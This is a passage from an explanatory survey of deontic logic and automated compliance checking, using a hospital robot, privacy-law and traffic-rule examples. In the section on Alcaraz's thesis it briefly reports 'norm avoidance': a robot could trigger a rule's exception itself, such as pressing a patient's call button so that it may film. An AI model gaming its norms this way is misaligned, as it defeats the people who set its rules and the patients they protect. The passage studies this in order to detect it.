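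Retroactive amendments are harder to handle. *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* (King, Dignum and Jonker, 2016) ext
ends InstAL with counts-as rules about rule changes, such as "a majority vote counts as repealing rule 7 with effect from last Monday". The model has one timeline of events, as in the hospital's table, and another of successive versions of the rules. Each version has its own account of the whole past. After a retroactive amendment, the old version still shows what the rules implied at the time, and the new version shows what they now imply about the same events.

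In this model, a change is lawful if a rule in force makes it lawful and the conditions of that rule still hold after the change takes effect. The second requirement deals with amendments that undermine themselves. Suppose a parliament votes to repeal, with effect from the beginning, the rule that gives it the power to repeal rules. If the repeal succeeded, the parliament would never have had the power to make it. The model therefore treats the repeal as having no effect.

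One retroactive change can also undo another. In another case, a parliament makes a rule that new fences must be white, and somebody builds a fence. A monarch then cancels the rule retroactively, which removes the duty to paint the fence white. The parliament later takes away the monarch's power to cancel rules, also retroactively. The cancellation then counts as never having taken effect, so the duty returns.

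The most instructive case is based on changes to British tax law. At first, UK residents in a business partnership owe tax even if the partnership is in Jersey. The government retroactively narrows the rule to partnerships in the UK, then extends it to foreign partnerships again, but without creating tax debts for the past. Finally, it tries to restore the original rule retroactively. If its power is unlimited, it succeeds, and a UK resident in a Jersey partnership owes tax for the earlier year.

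King and colleagues then rerun the case with a limit modelled on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bars retroactive criminal punishment. A change now fails if it creates a past obligation that did not exist in the previous version. The last amendment has two parts, repealing the current rule and restoring the original. The repeal harms nobody retroactively, so it goes through. The restoration fails. The country ends up with no tax rule for partnerships at all, which no legislator wanted. (Treating a tax debt as a criminal matter is also a stretch, so this is better evidence about the logic than about human rights law.)

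A hospital could run into the same problem if it replaces a privacy rule with a stricter one and backdates both the removal and the addition. It should make the replacement a single change that succeeds or fails as a whole. It may also want to ban backdated breaches, because the robot's supplier may owe a penalty for each one and could not have designed the robot to follow a rule that did not exist yet. A parliament's reason for such a ban does not apply here, since a robot cannot feel unfairly treated. The hospital can still run old logs through the new rules to count the past door openings that would be breaches today, but it should store those results separately from the verdicts under the rules of the time.

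### Who writes the rules, and how well they have worked

Padget and colleagues acknowledge that writing rules in InstAL takes substantial knowledge of logic, and that people are bad at foreseeing how rules interact across many possible orders of events. The rules also need upkeep, because InstAL treats anything without a permission as prohibited. If the robot gets a new ability, such as calling the lift, the program will report violations until somebody adds a permission. InstAL also has no clock, so a duty to delete footage within a day works only if a timer adds a "day over" event to the log.

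Kouvaras and colleagues try to reduce the need for experts with genRTEC, a method that prompts a language model to turn short descriptions in plain English into rules for the Run-Time Event Calculus. A conventional program then applies the rules to the events. This takes less computation than having a language model read every event, as the verifier of Pitis and colleagues does, and a person can inspect the rules before they are used. Kouvaras and colleagues tested genRTEC on protocols for e-commerce, voting and argumentation and on four further domains, and report high accuracy with no loss of speed. But they measure accuracy against hand-written rules. If the expert forgot that a robot can switch its camera on after opening the door, a generated rule with the same omission would score well.

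Conflicts between contexts need a human decision. Padget and colleagues distinguish a weak conflict, where a fact is true in one institution and false in another, from a strong one, where one institution obliges an agent to do what another does not permit. The hospital's fire rules and its privacy policy would be in strong conflict during a fire alarm. Software can find such conflicts by searching through possible sequences of events, and can then suggest changes to the rules. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, applies a similar method to levels of law, checking whether concrete regulations could lead to outcomes that a directive or a human rights charter forbids. The suggested repairs change as little as possible, but the smallest change may not be the best policy, so someone at the hospital would still have to choose between privacy and fire safety.

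Most of these systems have had little testing outside demonstrations. Researchers have used InstAL to model phones in an imagined 4G network, characters in the virtual world Second Life and vehicles in a traffic simulator. Its main worked example, a call for tenders for a building contract, follows one invented sequence of events in which everything goes to plan. InstAL's *Guide* completes only the first phase of that example. King and colleagues worked through five cases and left the software for future work. The Run-Time Event Calculus has the best evidence, but that evidence mostly concerns speed and agreement with experts' rules.

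The more important figure for a privacy officer would be how often the program agrees with a careful person who knows what happened on the ward. The hospital could measure this by having two officers judge a few hundred door openings before they see the program's results. Where the officers agree with each other but not with the program, either a rule is wrong or the log lacks something they knew.

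## Deciding whether an obligation was met

In the hospital's program, rule 5 classified an intrusion as a breach without a separate step to determine what the robot ought to have done. That is enough for a simple prohibition, but it is harder to judge a duty with a deadline, or one that begins only when the robot has broken another rule.

### Obligation defined by violation

The logician Alan Ross Anderson defined obligation in much the same way as rule 5. He took "A is obligatory" to mean that, necessarily, if A does not hold, someone has violated a norm. In symbols, O A = □(¬A → s), where □ stands for "necessarily", ¬ for "not" and s for "someone has violated a norm". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) treats this as equivalent to Stig Kanger's definition, on which A is obligatory if A necessarily holds whenever all norms are met.

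Without the word "necessarily", everything the robot did would have been obligatory, because elementary logic treats "if not A, then there is a violation" as true whenever A is true.

An officer can apply the definition to a log. If the policy forbids intruding and the log shows an intrusion, s follows. But s is a single constant for the whole policy, so the officer learns only that the robot violated some norm. A programmer can fix this with a separate constant for each norm.

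Other problems are harder to fix:

- **Circularity.** If s means that someone has violated an obligation, the definition relies on the idea it is supposed to explain. Anderson initially took s to mean something like liability to a sanction. That avoids the circle unless "liable" means that punishment is permissible, but it also suggests that a norm with no sanction obliges nobody.
- **The kind of necessity.** No law of physics connects an open door with a violation. The connection holds only given the hospital's rules. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* notes that Anderson also tried a stricter conditional, from relevance logic, in place of "necessarily, if". Lokhorst (2006), in *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally*, studies systems of this kind, in which a constant for "the good thing" implies whatever is obligatory.
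- **Unwanted obligations.** Anything that necessarily follows from an obligatory act also becomes obligatory. If the robot must delete some footage, it must also "delete the footage or publish it", and by publishing the footage it would fulfil that obligation. Alf Ross raised this problem in 1941 with the example of posting or burning a letter. An officer can avoid it by giving verdicts only on obligations in the policy, and not on everything that follows from them.

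### Duties that begin with a violation

Anderson's definition yields the same theorems about obligation as standard deontic logic, the usual starting point in the field. In that logic, A is obligatory if A holds in every acceptable situation, and nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm found a simple case that this logic cannot handle. The case involves a contrary-to-duty obligation, which takes effect when someone violates another obligation.

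In Chisholm's example, a man ought to help his neighbours, and ought to tell them he is coming only if he goes. In a version for the hospital, the robot must send the privacy officer an incident report if it films a patient. Let f stand for "the robot films the patient" and r for "the robot sends a report".

| Statement | Formula |
|---|---|
| The robot ought not to film. | O¬f |
| It ought to be that if the robot doesn't film, it sends no report. | O(¬f → ¬r) |
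| If the robot films, it ought to send a report. | f → O r |
| The robot films. | f |

All four statements could be true on an ordinary night, since false reports waste the officer's time. But the first two formulas imply that the robot ought not to send a report, and the last two imply that it ought to. In standard deontic logic, the policy and the log therefore contradict each other.

Rewriting the formulas doesn't help, because each rewrite makes one of the hospital's rules redundant. If the duty to report becomes O(f → r), it follows from the ban on filming alone, and so does "it ought to be that if the robot films, it shreds the patient's file". If the rule against false reports becomes ¬f → O¬r, it follows from the fact that the robot filmed.

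Another option, allowing conflicting obligations, is not enough on its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that if the rest of the logic stays the same, a single conflict makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. The logic also implies that the robot ought both to refrain from filming and to report that it filmed, a result known as the "pragmatic oddity".

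Many logicians instead write the duty to report as a special conditional, O(r | f), meaning "given f, r is obligatory". They disagree about when an unconditional duty follows from it. Factual detachment allows the inference when the condition is true, so the robot ought to report because it filmed. Deontic detachment allows the inference when the condition is obligatory, so the robot ought not to report because it ought not to have filmed. Accepting both without restriction brings back the contradiction.

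The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise that allows factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. This suits the privacy officer because the events in last night's log are all settled. The robot could still avoid filming until 02:13, so its duty to report began only then. The officer can record "violated" for the ban on filming and give a separate verdict on the report.

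Timing does not help when both duties apply to the same act. In Forrester's example from 1984, a person ought not to kill, but ought to kill gently if they do kill. The hospital might likewise require the robot to use the camera's lowest resolution if it films at all. A robot that films at low resolution fulfils this duty but violates the ban on filming. Judging each duty separately still works, as long as nobody takes "fulfilled" as permission to film.

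Carmo and Jones distinguish what an agent ideally ought to do from what it actually ought to do once some facts are fixed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to this solution because "ought" does not seem to have two meanings. That may be right, but an audit can still usefully report whether the robot avoided the violation and, if it didn't, whether it then did what the policy required.

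### Deadlines and conditions to maintain

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express when things have to happen. It describes a sequence of states using operators such as G ("always from now on"), F ("now or at some later time") and U ("until"). For example, G¬f means the robot never films. LTL was designed for infinite sequences, but there is also a version for finite ones, in which G p is true if p holds at every entry from the current one through the last, and F p is true if p holds at one or more of them.

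*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori 2014) distinguishes two kinds of obligation that need different operators. An achievement obligation, such as deleting the footage within 24 hours, requires a condition to hold at least once while the obligation is in force. A maintenance obligation, such as keeping the camera off from 22:00 to 06:00, requires a condition to hold the whole time. Prohibitions are usually maintenance obligations.

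As in Criado and Such's rules, one log entry can show that the robot fulfilled an achievement obligation or violated a maintenance obligation. An evaluator can be certain that it violated an achievement obligation or fulfilled a maintenance obligation only when the time is up. If a programmer treats an obligation to keep the camera off as an achievement obligation, a robot that turned its camera off at midnight and on again a minute later would be judged to have met it.

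The policy must also specify what happens at and after the deadline. In King's framework, an agent that does the required thing at the exact moment of the deadline is still on time. A violation lasts until somebody repairs it, but an obligation lasts only until the agent fulfils or violates it, so missing the deadline ends the duty to delete the footage. A hospital that still wants the footage deleted needs another rule, a contrary-to-duty obligation such as "if the robot misses the deadline, it must delete the footage at once".

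*A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti, 2021) translates norms about what must or must not happen within a time interval into rules that a program can run. The system also accounts for logical relations between actions. For example, if wiping a memory card implies deleting every file on it, a robot that wiped its card in time has fulfilled its duty to delete the footage.

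### Which norms a finite record can settle

The finite version of LTL assumes that nothing happens after the last log entry. That is right for a completed shift but not for a check at 03:00. At that time the log contains no deletion, so "the robot deletes the footage at some time" counts as false, although the robot still has almost a day to delete it.

While the robot is still working, the officer has to consider every way the log could continue. The robot has violated a norm if no continuation would satisfy it, and has fulfilled the norm if every continuation would. The table applies this test, assuming that the log is accurate and the robot stays in service indefinitely.

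| Norm | Can a log prove a violation? | Can a log prove fulfilment? |
|---|---|---|
| Never film without consent | yes | no |
| Test the emergency brake at some time | no | yes |
| After each filming, delete the footage at some time | no | no |
| Delete the 02:13 footage within 24 hours | yes | yes |
| Delete all footage within 24 hours of filming | yes | no |

A monitor can never decide whether the norm in the third row was met or violated. The robot might still delete footage it has kept for a long time, and even if it has deleted everything so far, it might film again and keep the result. Adding a deadline for deletion makes violations detectable. The hospital can also limit the norm to a period, such as one shift or one year, so that a monitor can prove it was met.

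A single log cannot show whether an agent met a norm about probabilities either. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, consider duties such as reaching a goal while avoiding a pit with a probability of at least 0.5. An agent could fall into the pit and still have met this duty, because the duty allows some chance of falling in. On their account, an agent has an obligation if acting optimally would bring about what the obligation requires, and it meets the obligation by acting optimally. An evaluator therefore has to examine the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. With many logs, the evaluator could estimate the probability but not prove it.

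### Four verdicts

With this test, the officer can define the four verdicts more exactly, for each occasion on which a norm might apply:

- **Inactive:** the condition that brings the norm into force did not hold, or an exception removed the duty.
- **Fulfilled:** the norm was in force, and every possible continuation of the log satisfies it.
- **Violated:** the norm was in force, and no possible continuation satisfies it.
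- **Undecided:** the log leaves more than one of these verdicts open.

A verdict may be undecided because the deadline has not passed or because the log lacks a relevant fact. The officer should note which reason applies, because waiting helps only in the first case.

A temporal formula that is only true or false loses some of these distinctions. "Whenever the robot films, it deletes the footage within 24 hours" is true of a robot that deleted ten recordings on time and also of one that never filmed. A report of "100% compliance" should therefore include how often the norm was in force.

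A checker has to resolve exceptions before it compares the obligations with the log. *Permission to Speak* (Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues, 2009) defines conformance as doing everything the policy obliges one to do. Its system first resolves the exceptions to obtain a consistent set of obligations and permissions, then checks whether the organisation met the obligations.

### Governatori's privacy act

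Governatori's paper describes a case in which a plausible set of temporal formulas gives the wrong verdict. He imagines a privacy act with three sections, modelled on Australian law:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden, except under a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

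The act treats personal and medical information as separate categories. Suppose a software agent without a court order collects both at once, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying the personal information excuses its collection, but the agent never had permission to collect it. The agent therefore had no permission to collect medical information either, and it violated section 3. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, who all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

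To formalise the act, let A stand for collecting personal information, B for destroying it unread, C for having a court order and D for collecting medical information. A prohibition on A becomes G¬A, "A never happens". Deontic logic usually defines permission as the absence of a prohibition, so "A is permitted" becomes ¬G¬A, which is equivalent to F A, "A happens at some time". Governatori also adds an operator, ⊗, for compensation. The formula ¬A ⊗ B is true if A never happens, or if A happens and B happens at the same time or later. The act then becomes four formulas:

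| Formula | Intended meaning | Why it is true of the agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | Without a court order, A is forbidden, and B compensates for a violation. | A happened, and B followed. |
| C → F A | With a court order, A is permitted. | There was no court order. |
| G¬A → G¬D | If A is forbidden, so is D. | A happened, so "A never happens" is false. |
| F A → F D | If A is permitted, so is D. | A and D both happened. |

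All four formulas are true, so the agent appears to have complied. The error comes from translating "permitted" as "A happens at some time". This becomes true once the agent has illegally collected personal information, so the violation counts as a permission.

### Whether the logic or the encoding is at fault

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that this shows only that "permitted" does not mean "will happen". They describe the outcomes directly in ordinary LTL:

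- **Fully compliant:** G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)). At every moment there is a court order, or the agent collects nothing.
- **Weakly compliant:** F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D). The agent illegally collects personal information at least once, destroys it each time, and never illegally collects medical information.
- **Violating:** F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B))). At some moment without a court order, the agent collects medical information, or it collects personal information and never destroys it.

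Every possible run fits exactly one of these formulas. The agent in the example collected medical information without a court order, so the formulas correctly classify its run as violating.

The formulas would still need work before a monitor could use them. While an agent is running, nobody can prove from a log that it will *never* destroy the personal information. Alechina and colleagues note that a real norm would set a time limit. They also suggest replacing B with "the agent does not read the data until it has destroyed them", because the whole period between collection and destruction matters.

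Governatori had already conceded that his example works against only one formalisation. He objects more broadly that someone has to work out which runs are legal before writing formulas like these, so the legal reasoning happens outside the logic. He also argues that if F cannot stand for permission, LTL cannot represent permissions, even though they help determine which obligations are in force.

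Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni support part of each side's case in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that no LTL operator can represent obligation. Suppose a formula meant "p is obligatory when q" and was true of exactly the runs that comply with this obligation. Its negation would mean that p is not obligatory when q, which amounts to a permission. No run can violate a permission, so every run complies with it and the negation would have to be true of every run. The formula and its negation would then both be true of any run that complies with the obligation, which is impossible.

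But LTL can still describe the runs that comply. For example, G(q → p) describes the runs that meet a single obligation to do p when q holds. The wrong verdict on the privacy act therefore comes from the encoding. Governatori is right, though, that the legal reasoning has to happen outside LTL. An LTL formula describes what happens in a run, whereas "the agent may collect personal information" describes the rules, and the same events can happen under different rules.

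Software can do some of this reasoning. Neufeld and colleagues use a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic to check, for every combination of facts that could describe a state, whether some obligation would be in force but unmet. Their method then produces an LTL formula that rules out every state with such an obligation. With n facts there are 2^n combinations, but the method needs to run only once for each set of norms.

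Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another duty has been violated, remain a problem. Neufeld and colleagues tested their method in a game where a merchant must avoid dangerous areas and, if in danger, negotiate with bandits by giving up its goods. A formula that required full compliance kept the merchant at home, because it could not leave without entering a dangerous area. A formula that accepted weak compliance dropped the duty to avoid danger, and the best route then went through two dangerous areas, although one was avoidable. A single pass-or-fail formula makes one of the two duties redundant, so an evaluator is better off judging each separately.

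Changing the formal language does not by itself correct a badly encoded norm. *Evaluating Compliance* (Chesani et al., 2018) shows how to translate any LTL formula into SCIFF, a framework based on logic programming, without changing which behaviour complies. A formula that wrongly counts an agent as compliant would therefore still do so after translation.

### Exceptions, priorities and compensation in one system

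Defeasible deontic logic adds obligations and permissions to the defeasible rules of Governatori and Rotolo. It can represent the privacy act almost as written:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden. If the agent does so anyway, it must destroy the information unread, which compensates for the violation.
2. If there is a court order, collecting personal information is permitted.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden.
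4. If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information.

Rule 2 outranks rule 1, and rule 4 outranks rule 3. The table compares two logs in which the agent collects both kinds of information at once and later destroys the personal information unread.

| | No court order | Court order |
|---|---|---|
| May the agent collect personal information? | no, rule 1 applies | yes, rule 2 outranks rule 1 |
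| Ban on collecting personal information | violated | inactive |
| Duty to destroy it unread | fulfilled, which compensates | inactive |
| May the agent collect medical information? | no, rule 3 applies | yes, rule 4 outranks rule 3 |
| Ban on collecting medical information | violated | inactive |

The left-hand column contains the verdict that the four temporal formulas missed. Rule 4 requires proof that collecting personal information is *permitted*, and only rule 2 can supply that proof. The fact that the agent collected the information does not show that it was permitted to.

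If rule 1 said "if the agent collects personal information, it must destroy it", the duty would apply even to information collected under a court order, so Governatori makes the duty depend on a *violation*. He adds that not every duty triggered by a violation compensates for it; killing gently, for example, doesn't make up for killing. Whoever writes the rules has to say which duties compensate.

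Like the defeasible counts-as rules, this logic needs a complete log, because it treats an unrecorded act as unproved. The version Neufeld and colleagues use also has no built-in representation of time, so a program such as the event calculus must compute which facts hold at each moment.

### Not complying without violating

In a 2026 thesis on norm-following agents, Alcaraz distinguishes failing to comply with a norm from violating it, which people often treat as the same. An agent fails to *comply* whenever it does not do what the norm requires, even if there is an exception, but it *violates* the norm only if no exception defeats the norm. Alcaraz acknowledges that this use of "compliance" is unusual.

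The thesis also distinguishes a deactivated norm, whose condition does not hold, from a defeated one, whose condition holds but to which an exception applies. Suppose the rule is "if a patient is in the room, do not film", with an exception for emergencies, and the robot films in room 12. The norm is deactivated if there is no patient in the room, and defeated if there is a patient but also an emergency.

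| Situation | Status of the norm | Did the robot comply? | Did it violate the norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room is empty | deactivated | not applicable | no |
| A patient is there and has called for help | defeated | no | no |
| A patient is there and has not called | in force | no | yes |

(For prohibitions, the thesis's definition of violation leaves out the condition about exceptions. Alcaraz presumably means it to apply, since otherwise no permission could excuse a forbidden act.)

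The verdict "inactive" covers both situations in which the robot did not violate the norm. Recording them separately lets the hospital count how often the robot relied on the exception. A high count could mean that there were many emergencies, or that the robot had found a way to trigger the exception itself, for instance by pressing the call button on its way in. Alcaraz calls this way of gaming norms "norm avoidance". The thesis tests remedies for it in settings that differ in whether the agent caused the exception and whether it could have reached its goal while complying fully.

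### When norms genuinely conflict

In some conflicts, one obligation clearly overrides the other. In what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Plato's Dilemma, the duty to rush a choking child to hospital overrides a promise to meet a friend for lunch. Alcaraz describes two ways to treat an obligation that conflicts with a permission to do otherwise. Either the obligation still holds and departing from it is a violation, or the permission creates an exception and there is no violation. Similarly, if the robot delivers medicine late because it stopped to help a patient who had fallen, the hospital must decide whether to record a justified violation or no violation.

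When two norms conflict and neither overrides the other, the verdict depends on the logic used to judge the case. Suppose one hospital rule requires the robot to keep the ward door open at night, another requires it to keep the door closed, and nobody has ranked them. In defeasible deontic logic, as with unranked counts-as rules, neither conclusion is provable, so the robot can't violate either obligation. In a logic that tolerates conflicts, both obligations hold and the robot violates one whatever it does. The second result seems better for an audit because it exposes the flaw in the policy, though it would be unfair to penalise the robot's supplier for the violation.

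A logic that tolerates conflicting obligations has to give up some principles of standard deontic logic, because otherwise a single conflict would make everything obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has promised both to meet Jones and not to meet Jones. This person also ought to visit Tom and, if they visit Tom, to hand over a letter. The letter has nothing to do with Jones, but in the main conflict-tolerant logics one can no longer infer that the person ought to hand it over. More recent "adaptive" logics keep this inference by suspending the principles only for the duties that conflict.

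Other conflicts depend on circumstances and cannot be found by reading the rules alone. Suppose the robot must deliver medicine to room 3 and room 9 by 02:15, but has time to reach only one of them. The two duties do not contradict each other, so a monitor would record one as fulfilled and one as violated, just as it would if the robot could have reached both but was slow. To tell these cases apart, the officer must work out whether any possible run would have met both deadlines, given the distance between the rooms, the robot's top speed and when it received the orders.

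## Turning vague legal terms into measurable conditions: the case of traffic rules

Traffic law is the best-developed case of judging recorded behaviour by abstract norms, and most of the work is defining the law's terms. For over a decade, researchers have tried to connect the positions, speeds and accelerations a car records with duties such as keeping a safe distance.

In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Rizaldi and Althoff argued that nobody can hold a vehicle responsible for a collision if engineers can prove that it always satisfies the traffic rules. They took five highway rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and wrote them in logic so that a program could check them against a black-box recording of the car and the vehicles around it.

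| Rule | What the formal version checks |
|---|---|
| Avoid damage to the road and to other road users | The car's outline never overlaps with another vehicle or the road's edge. |
| Drive in the rightmost lane unless overtaking | The car is in the rightmost free lane unless it is overtaking. |
| Adapt speed to the road, the weather, signs and other vehicles | The car's speed is below the posted limit. |
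| Keep enough distance to avoid a collision in an emergency stop | The cars would not touch if both braked at the same moment and equally hard. |
| Brake only for safety reasons, and show brake lights | The brake lights are on whenever the car slows down. |

Some of the formal versions require less than the rules themselves. A car can drive just under the speed limit in thick fog, or brake for no reason as long as its lights work, and still satisfy the formal version. Rizaldi and Althoff acknowledge that they found "visibility" and "safety reasons" hard to define.

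The first formal rule is too strict. A stationary car breaks it when another car hits it from behind, because the two outlines overlap. A car that satisfies all five formal rules is therefore never in a collision, so the claim about responsibility has no cases to apply to. An engineer could change the rule to "do not *cause* a collision", but a program checking this would first have to determine who was responsible.

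The printed formula for the lane rule contains a logical mistake. It exempts a car only if the car is both a priority vehicle, such as an ambulance, and overtaking, so an ordinary car may never overtake. Rizaldi and Althoff explain that either condition is enough.

### Codifying a rule and concretising its terms

Two years later, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues named the two tasks involved. Codification means writing the structure of a rule in a logical language while leaving terms such as "overtaking" undefined. Concretisation means defining those terms by conditions a program can compute from the trace. The lane rule contains a codification error, while treating "adapted to the weather" as "below the posted limit" is a poor concretisation.

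The team, which included lawyers, worked on a paragraph of the German traffic code about overtaking. A driver who moves to the left lane to overtake must not endanger anyone behind, must return to the right lane "as soon as possible" and must not obstruct the vehicle they have overtaken. In linear temporal logic, where G means "always", the codified rules are:

- G(begin-overtaking → safe-distance-to-rear)
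- G(merging ↔ safe-to-return)
- G(finish-overtaking → safe-distance-to-rear)

The lawyers' analysis linked "endanger" and "obstruct" to distance. According to German court rulings, a driver may pull out even if someone behind has to slow down, provided that the driver behind can do so safely. The gap must be long enough for the vehicle behind to stop in time if the one in front brakes unexpectedly. There is no fixed minimum in metres, because the distance needed depends on the road surface, the speeds and the driver's reaction time.

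To concretise "overtaking", Rizaldi and colleagues use four points in time:

1. At t1, the car first touches the line between the lanes.
2. At t2, it is completely in the left lane.
3. At t3, it touches the line again on its way back.
4. At t4, it is completely back in its original lane.

"Begin-overtaking" is true from t1 to t2, "merging" at t3, and "finish-overtaking" from t3 to t4. The program finds these times by comparing a rectangle around the car with the lane boundaries.

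If the program finds t1 and t2 but no return, it discards them and looks for another manoeuvre. Under this definition, a car that pulls out dangerously in front of a faster one, passes a truck and then stays in the left lane has not overtaken anything, so it fulfils the rule about endangering traffic behind. But German courts count passing a vehicle as overtaking whether or not the driver changes back, as Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) note in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*.

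### How large a gap is safe

For "safe distance", Rizaldi and colleagues imagine that the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can, and that the one behind keeps its speed for a reaction time δ before doing the same. Write v for speed and b for the strength of braking. In the basic case, the gap must be larger than

d = v(rear) × δ + v(rear)² / 2b(rear) − v(front)² / 2b(front)

The first term is the distance the rear vehicle travels before its driver reacts. The second is the rear vehicle's braking distance, and the third is the front vehicle's braking distance, which gives the rear vehicle extra room.

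Suppose a recorder shows two cars 20 metres apart, both travelling at 16.7 m/s (about 60 km/h). If both can brake at 8 m/s², the braking distances cancel and the required gap is the speed multiplied by the reaction time. The table applies the formula to this case. The speed, the braking strength and the one-second reaction time come from a simulation by Rizaldi and colleagues, but the comparison is a new calculation.

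| Reaction time | Braking of the rear car | Required gap | Verdict on 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 m/s² | any gap | fulfilled |
| 1 second | 8 m/s² | 16.7 m | fulfilled |
| 1.5 seconds | 8 m/s² | about 25 m | violated |
| 1 second | 6 m/s² | 22.5 m | violated |

The first row uses the assumption that Rizaldi and Althoff made in 2015 to simplify their formula. That assumption would allow a car to follow another at 60 km/h with a gap of one metre.

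The recorder is equally accurate in all four rows. The verdict changes because the reaction time and the available braking are assumptions about an emergency that never happened. An evaluator could make these assumptions explicit by reporting a range, such as "fulfilled for reaction times of up to 1.2 seconds, if both cars brake equally hard". A court could then decide which reaction time to expect from the driver behind.

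Rizaldi and colleagues used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that their checker accepts a gap exactly when the two vehicles would not collide under the assumptions. The checker has to do more than compare where the vehicles stop, because a car with stronger brakes than the one in front may be able to stop short of the other's final position but still hit it while both are moving. It uses a second formula for such cases. The proof rules out errors of this kind, but it does not establish that one second is the right reaction time.

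### Returning to the right lane "as soon as possible"

Rizaldi and colleagues then tested the rules on a simulated run of an autonomous vehicle controller. The car started at 16.7 m/s in the right lane, with a vehicle ahead at 11.1 m/s and another behind it in the left lane. The car pulled out at 0.8 seconds, began to return at 7.3 seconds and was back in its lane at 8.4 seconds. The run satisfied every rule except the one about merging.

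The codified rule requires the car to merge *if and only if* it is safe to return. The car did not merge too early, but it failed to merge at some moment when the gap was large enough. The distance formula allows a car at 16.7 m/s to return in front of one at 11.1 m/s with a gap of only 1.4 metres, because the faster car is pulling away. Few drivers would want another car to cut in that closely, so the controller may have been right to wait.

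The "if and only if" also seems too strict. "Merging" is true only at the instant t3, but a gap that is safe at t3 normally stays safe afterwards. Read literally, the formula would be violated a moment later because the car does not begin to merge again.

When Rizaldi and colleagues weakened the rule to "if the car merges, it is safe to return", the same run passed. The weaker rule forbids returning too early but doesn't limit how long the car stays in the left lane, so it drops the requirement to return "as soon as possible". Esterle and colleagues relax the rule in the same way, partly because the German code has several exceptions to the duty to keep right.

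A compromise would be to require the car to begin merging within a set number of seconds after the gap becomes safe. Rizaldi and colleagues mention a logic that can express such time limits. Someone would still have to choose the number, because the German code does not specify one.

### Why better definitions do not remove the problem

Vague terms such as "slowly" have borderline cases that are easy to foresee. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a further difficulty, which he called open texture. Even a term that seems clear may have to be applied to a case that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but its author may never have thought about a child's electric toy car. The safe-distance formula has the same weakness. A car on a tow rope is always too close to the one pulling it, so a monitor applying the formula would report a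 violation for the whole journey. Esterle and colleagues leave towing out of their set of rules.

Traffic law has fewer vague terms than most law. Prakken examines the Dutch rules in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* and finds that most are concrete, because road users have to coordinate quickly. Even so, drivers must keep right "as much as possible", avoid "unnecessary" noise and stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that stopping is "not reasonably possible".

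Other terms are easy for people to apply but hard for a program that has only sensor data. Dutch drivers may not cut across a motorised funeral procession, and they must give way to people who walk with difficulty. If the car recorded the procession only as a line of vehicles, an evaluator reading the trace can't apply the procession rule either.

The Dutch code also contains many conflicts between rules, but it settles most of them:

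- Traffic signs outrank general rules, and temporary signs outrank permanent ones.
- Traffic lights outrank signs about giving way.
- If two speed limits apply, the lower one counts.
- Instructions from a police officer outrank both signs and rules.

Courts have settled others. In 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court decided that a driver who performs a special manoeuvre, such as reversing, must give way to everyone, regardless of the other priority rules. Prakken thinks defeasible logic can represent this structure well. He suggests that software could also convert the priorities into explicit exceptions, so that an engineer who looks up "keep right" can see that it does not apply in a motorway traffic jam or when an officer directs the driver elsewhere.

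Logic is less useful for interpreting the terms or recognising a new exception. Prakken considers programs that reason from past court cases, but finds that Dutch decisions on traffic liability are too few and too varied to give reliable guidance. He suggests instead that industry and government agree on standards for what a car should do. A standard need not capture a term's full legal meaning, as long as a car that follows it stays within the law.

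That approach is sensible for designing a car, but a design standard is a poor test of whether a driver broke the law. If manufacturers agreed on a three-second gap, a car that kept a two-second gap would fail the standard but might still be driving lawfully. The same can happen with any strengthened norm.

A cautious car can also break a different rule. Google limited its self-driving cars to 25 mph on roads with a 35 mph limit, for safety. Californian police stopped one that was doing 24 mph with a queue of traffic behind it, because state law forbids driving so slowly that it impedes the normal flow.

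### Does obeying the rules protect anyone from liability?

Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, which forbids causing danger on the road or impeding traffic, is a close equivalent of the Californian rule. According to Prakken, it covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule forbids and creates an exception to any specific rule that would be dangerous to follow. Whether a car followed every specific rule therefore does not determine whether it drove lawfully.

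The claim that Rizaldi and Althoff made in 2015 fares worse when it comes to paying for damage. Under Article 185 of the same act, the owner of a motor vehicle is liable for harm to pedestrians and cyclists unless the accident was due to force majeure, meaning roughly that the driver could not have been expected to prevent it. The victim does not have to show that the driver broke a rule. Dutch courts seldom accept the defence:

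- A technical fault in the vehicle is not force majeure, and unusual weather generally isn't either.
- Drivers must expect adults and older children to make mistakes such as cycling without lights or crossing suddenly.
- If the victim is under 14, courts almost never accept the defence.

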